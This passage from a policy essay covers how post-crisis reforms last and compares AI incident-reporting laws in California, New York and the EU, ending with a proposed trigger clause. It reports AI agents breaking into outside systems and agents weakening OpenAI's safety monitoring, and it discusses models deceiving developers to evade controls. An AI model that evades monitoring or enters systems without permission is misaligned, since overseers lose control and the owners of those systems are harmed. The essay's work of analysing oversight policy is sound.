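If AI companies pay for their own auditors, as nuclear utilities pay for INPO, the audits do not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, as public health funding does. But the AI accord has no known equivalent of the insurance penalties that make utilities comply, and an auditor who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it.

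It is too early to tell whether the accord will last, since it was barely two months old in early December and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The one earlier test is discouraging. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, when interest in ChatGPT was high, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A company can abandon a voluntary promise even more easily because it doesn't have to wait for an election.

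Evidence on performance may arrive much sooner than it did for pandemics. ABC News reported that on October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so the next incident is unlikely to be years away. When it comes, it will be easy to check whether the company tells the people affected within days, rather than the three months Australia waited, and whether outside investigators can set their own terms. Hiring an auditor by December 31 would not answer either question.

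## How can rules made after a crisis be built to last?

An AI company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but passing a law does not guarantee that a reform will last either.

### What happens after a reform passes

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines six areas of American policy to find out why some widely praised reforms lasted while others eroded. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) notes that these reforms served the general public, often against the wishes of powerful groups. Pandemic preparedness also serves the general public, and it is hard to sustain because nearly everyone gains a little from it but hardly anyone gains enough to lobby for it.

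Airline deregulation is one of the reforms that lasted. A federal board had protected airlines from competition, and the 1978 law that ended this protection also abolished the board, so airlines that wanted protection again had no board to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress writes tax bills, and the loopholes came back, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013).

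In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik cited a study of how long federal programmes survive. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of being altered or ended, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. Taking 4.5% as the middle figure, the chance of either over a decade is

1 − 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 37%,

and the chance of outright termination is about 10%. Programmes that got through the first decade were safer. Most of the bodies that governments created because of COVID-19 are still in the dangerous period.

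Patashnik thinks reforms last when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead businesses or consumers to make investments that are costly to reverse, and weaken the groups that opposed them. He says it is hard to build a broad coalition for some policies, such as rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. Laws that only one party supports are also more likely to be repealed.

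Public support for crisis laws can also fade once conditions improve. Patashnik and Zelizer wondered whether people would still see a need for the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after ten good years on the stock market. Their doubt was justified. In 2018, eight years after the law passed, Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, collapsed in 2023, though tighter supervision might not have saved it.

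In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs studied pensions in four countries to find out when elected governments accept costs now for benefits later. He identifies three obstacles: voters may punish the government, the benefits are uncertain, and interest groups would rather win money from one another than invest it together. Canada overcame all three in the late 1990s, when it raised pension contributions from about 6% of covered pay to 9.9% to build a fund. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population, so no single government can easily undo the reform.

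### Drafts, statutes and money

Advocates who already have a draft can use the short period after a crisis when people are paying attention. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, he ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He issued the order within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been hard without the earlier bill. But people who draft early have to guess what the crisis will look like, and SB 53's drafters guessed wrong about the first crisis.

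A statute is more likely to last than an executive order because the next president or governor cannot revoke it alone. President Biden's AI order lasted 15 months, whereas the law requiring a White House pandemic office remained in force even when the office was empty. But statutes are harder to correct, so an error in a definition can remain until legislators find time to pass another bill.

Funding is harder to protect than legal authority. Congress gave BioShield ten years of funding in advance but later moved much of it elsewhere. Industry fees may be more reliable. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products, under a law that Congress must renew every five years. Congress has renewed it every time, while the main pandemic preparedness law lapsed in 2023. The drug industry is rich and lobbies for renewal, because without the fees the FDA would lose reviewers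 and approvals would take longer. However, the fees also make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates.

### Keeping a rule in use

Auditors and insurers could become the same kind of defenders for AI rules. California has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. If these businesses grow, they will have a reason to fight repeal even if the audits achieve nothing. Legislators who listen to them may then find it hard to tell useful audits from useless ones.

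Regular work keeps staff in practice between emergencies. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. This gives state staff something to read even in a year without incidents. Canada's disease warning network also had daily work but still deteriorated, so routine work helps only if someone checks the results.

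Drills test whether people can do what the plan assumes, but an unrealistic drill can be worse than none. When a tsunami struck the Japanese city of Kamaishi in 2011, nearly all of its roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived, many because their schools had taught them to run for high ground without waiting for instructions. But some residents had practised evacuating to a convenient community centre that was too low to be a proper refuge, and more than 100 people who went there during the tsunami died.

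### Making governments respond

After a disaster, an independent investigation can establish what happened before people settle on competing accounts, but governments often ignore the findings. American transport law addresses this by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days, and to give reasons for refusing any. Congress considered an independent commission on COVID-19 but left it out of the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Britain has a statutory inquiry, but it has taken years and cost well over £100 million, and the government has not accepted everything it proposed.

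Automatic triggers remove the need for a decision when politicians are most likely to hesitate. The World Bank tried one after the West African Ebola outbreak. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold bonds on the condition that, if an outbreak met set criteria, investors' money would go to poor countries instead of being repaid. For Ebola, one criterion was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed about 2,300 people but stayed almost entirely within the country, so the bonds paid nothing. For COVID-19 they paid about $196 million, more than a month after WHO had called it a pandemic. The criteria were this strict because investors wanted to prevent false alarms.

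Emergency powers need the opposite kind of automatic rule, one that ends them. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. Such limits can make strong measures acceptable to people who fear the measures will become permanent. But ministers imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law with weaker checks, so the 2020 Act's expiry date did not apply to the powers people minded most. An expiry date can also end a power during an emergency because legislators are deadlocked over something else.

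### Can a lasting law be a lasting mistake?

Making rules durable can also preserve mistakes, because frightened people may write bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency later used one section of it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

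Building a review into a crisis law, as defenders of such laws suggest, may not be enough. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed the section used to justify the phone programme while the public and many legislators did not know how the agency was using it. A review does little good if the people voting lack the facts, so the law also needs to give an independent body access to the records and require it to publish what it can.

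The right kind of review also depends on the rule. Patashnik advises short expiry dates for programmes that will quickly win organised supporters, and at least a decade for programmes whose benefits are spread thinly. By that reasoning, powers to close businesses or shut down AI models should expire unless legislators renew them, since the people subject to those powers will draw attention to the renewal decision. An office that watches for outbreaks or AI incidents should be reviewed regularly but not close automatically, because few people would notice in time to save it.

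### Who must report an AI incident?

California and New York now have very similar AI laws. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also covers many smaller general-purpose models, but among general-purpose models it requires incident reporting only for those with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such risk. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

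| Rule | What companies must report | How fast | To whom | Who pays for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services (an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases) | The state, with no money set aside in the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, and also 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services (plus an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases) | Large developers |
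| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Public budgets |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | National regulators | Public budgets |
| White House accord | No legally binding duty | None | None | Companies pay for what they promise to do |

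California and New York count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

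Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and that California decided it did not meet the threshold in the state's law. New York's law probably would not have covered it either. The European definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code also mentions serious cybersecurity breaches.

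SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) lets New York's office recommend changes to any part of the law in annual reports starting in 2028. The office can also issue regulations that add reporting requirements, so it may be able to close some gaps without waiting for legislators.

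The laws also differ in funding and fines. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers will share the cost of New York's office, which protects the office from some budget cuts. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and it does not apply to smaller developers. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeated violations. In the EU, fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

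*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53's modest approach of first collecting evidence for better rules, because acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting late leaves people exposed. That is reasonable, but the law does not capture the year's most important incident, so it collects rather little evidence. The public will also see few details, because individual reports are confidential and the state publishes only anonymised summaries once a year.

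### What could undo these rules?

Some companies and officials have pushed for stricter rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that already has to comply may want its rivals to face the same costs, which is one way a regulation gains supporters. A state report in November 2026 went further. Its proposals included wider incident reporting, mandatory standards, independent testing and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they are adopted depends on a new governor and the legislature.

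Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

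Federal rules could be weaker or stronger than the state rules they replace. The greatest danger is that state laws stop applying before a federal agency has the staff and money to enforce the new rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act handle the change better by letting state officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent. California must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting the standard. Congress could use the same idea by ending state duties only once equivalent federal ones were working.

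Europe's problem is delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. Rules for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is a fair reason, but each postponement gives opponents more time to seek weaker rules and companies less reason to invest in complying. The duties on the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

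### A trigger clause for AI

A clause that avoided the World Bank's mistake would respond to warning signs before anyone had died. It might read like this:

1. A developer must notify the AI safety office within 72 hours, and the owner of any affected system within 24 hours, once it knows or should know that its AI has entered an outside computer system without the owner's permission, disabled or evaded safety monitoring, or contributed to a death, a serious injury or more than $10 million of damage.
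2. The developer must keep all relevant records for two years and give independent investigators access within ten days. Fees on all large developers pay for the investigation.
3. The developer must pause the kind of test or use that led to the incident for up to 30 days, unless the office publishes its reasons for ending the pause earlier.
4. The investigators must publish a report within 180 days, and the government must answer each recommendation within another 90.
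5. The power to order a pause expires after five years unless legislators renew it. The reporting duty does not expire, but the office reviews its thresholds every year.

This clause would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Australia would also have learned of the Medicare breach within a day of OpenAI discovering it, instead of months later.

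The clause could still fail. The words "should know" are meant to stop developers from avoiding reports by not looking, but courts might take years to decide how hard a company must look. The clause also relies on the developer to notify others, and if criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, the company that built it may never find out.

Too many reports could be as harmful as too few. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and evade monitoring in some trivial way in 1 of every 100,000. The office would receive 100 reports a day, and a serious one could easily go unread. Requiring reports only of "material" evasion would reduce the number, but companies would then decide what is material, which is roughly how SB 53's definition became too narrow.

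The 30-day pause is the part most likely to cause trouble. If the office has too few staff to investigate, the pause will expire and the company can resume the same work with nothing fixed. An indefinite pause would prevent that, but then an understaffed office could shut down a business by failing to act, which would give the company a strong reason to campaign for repeal.
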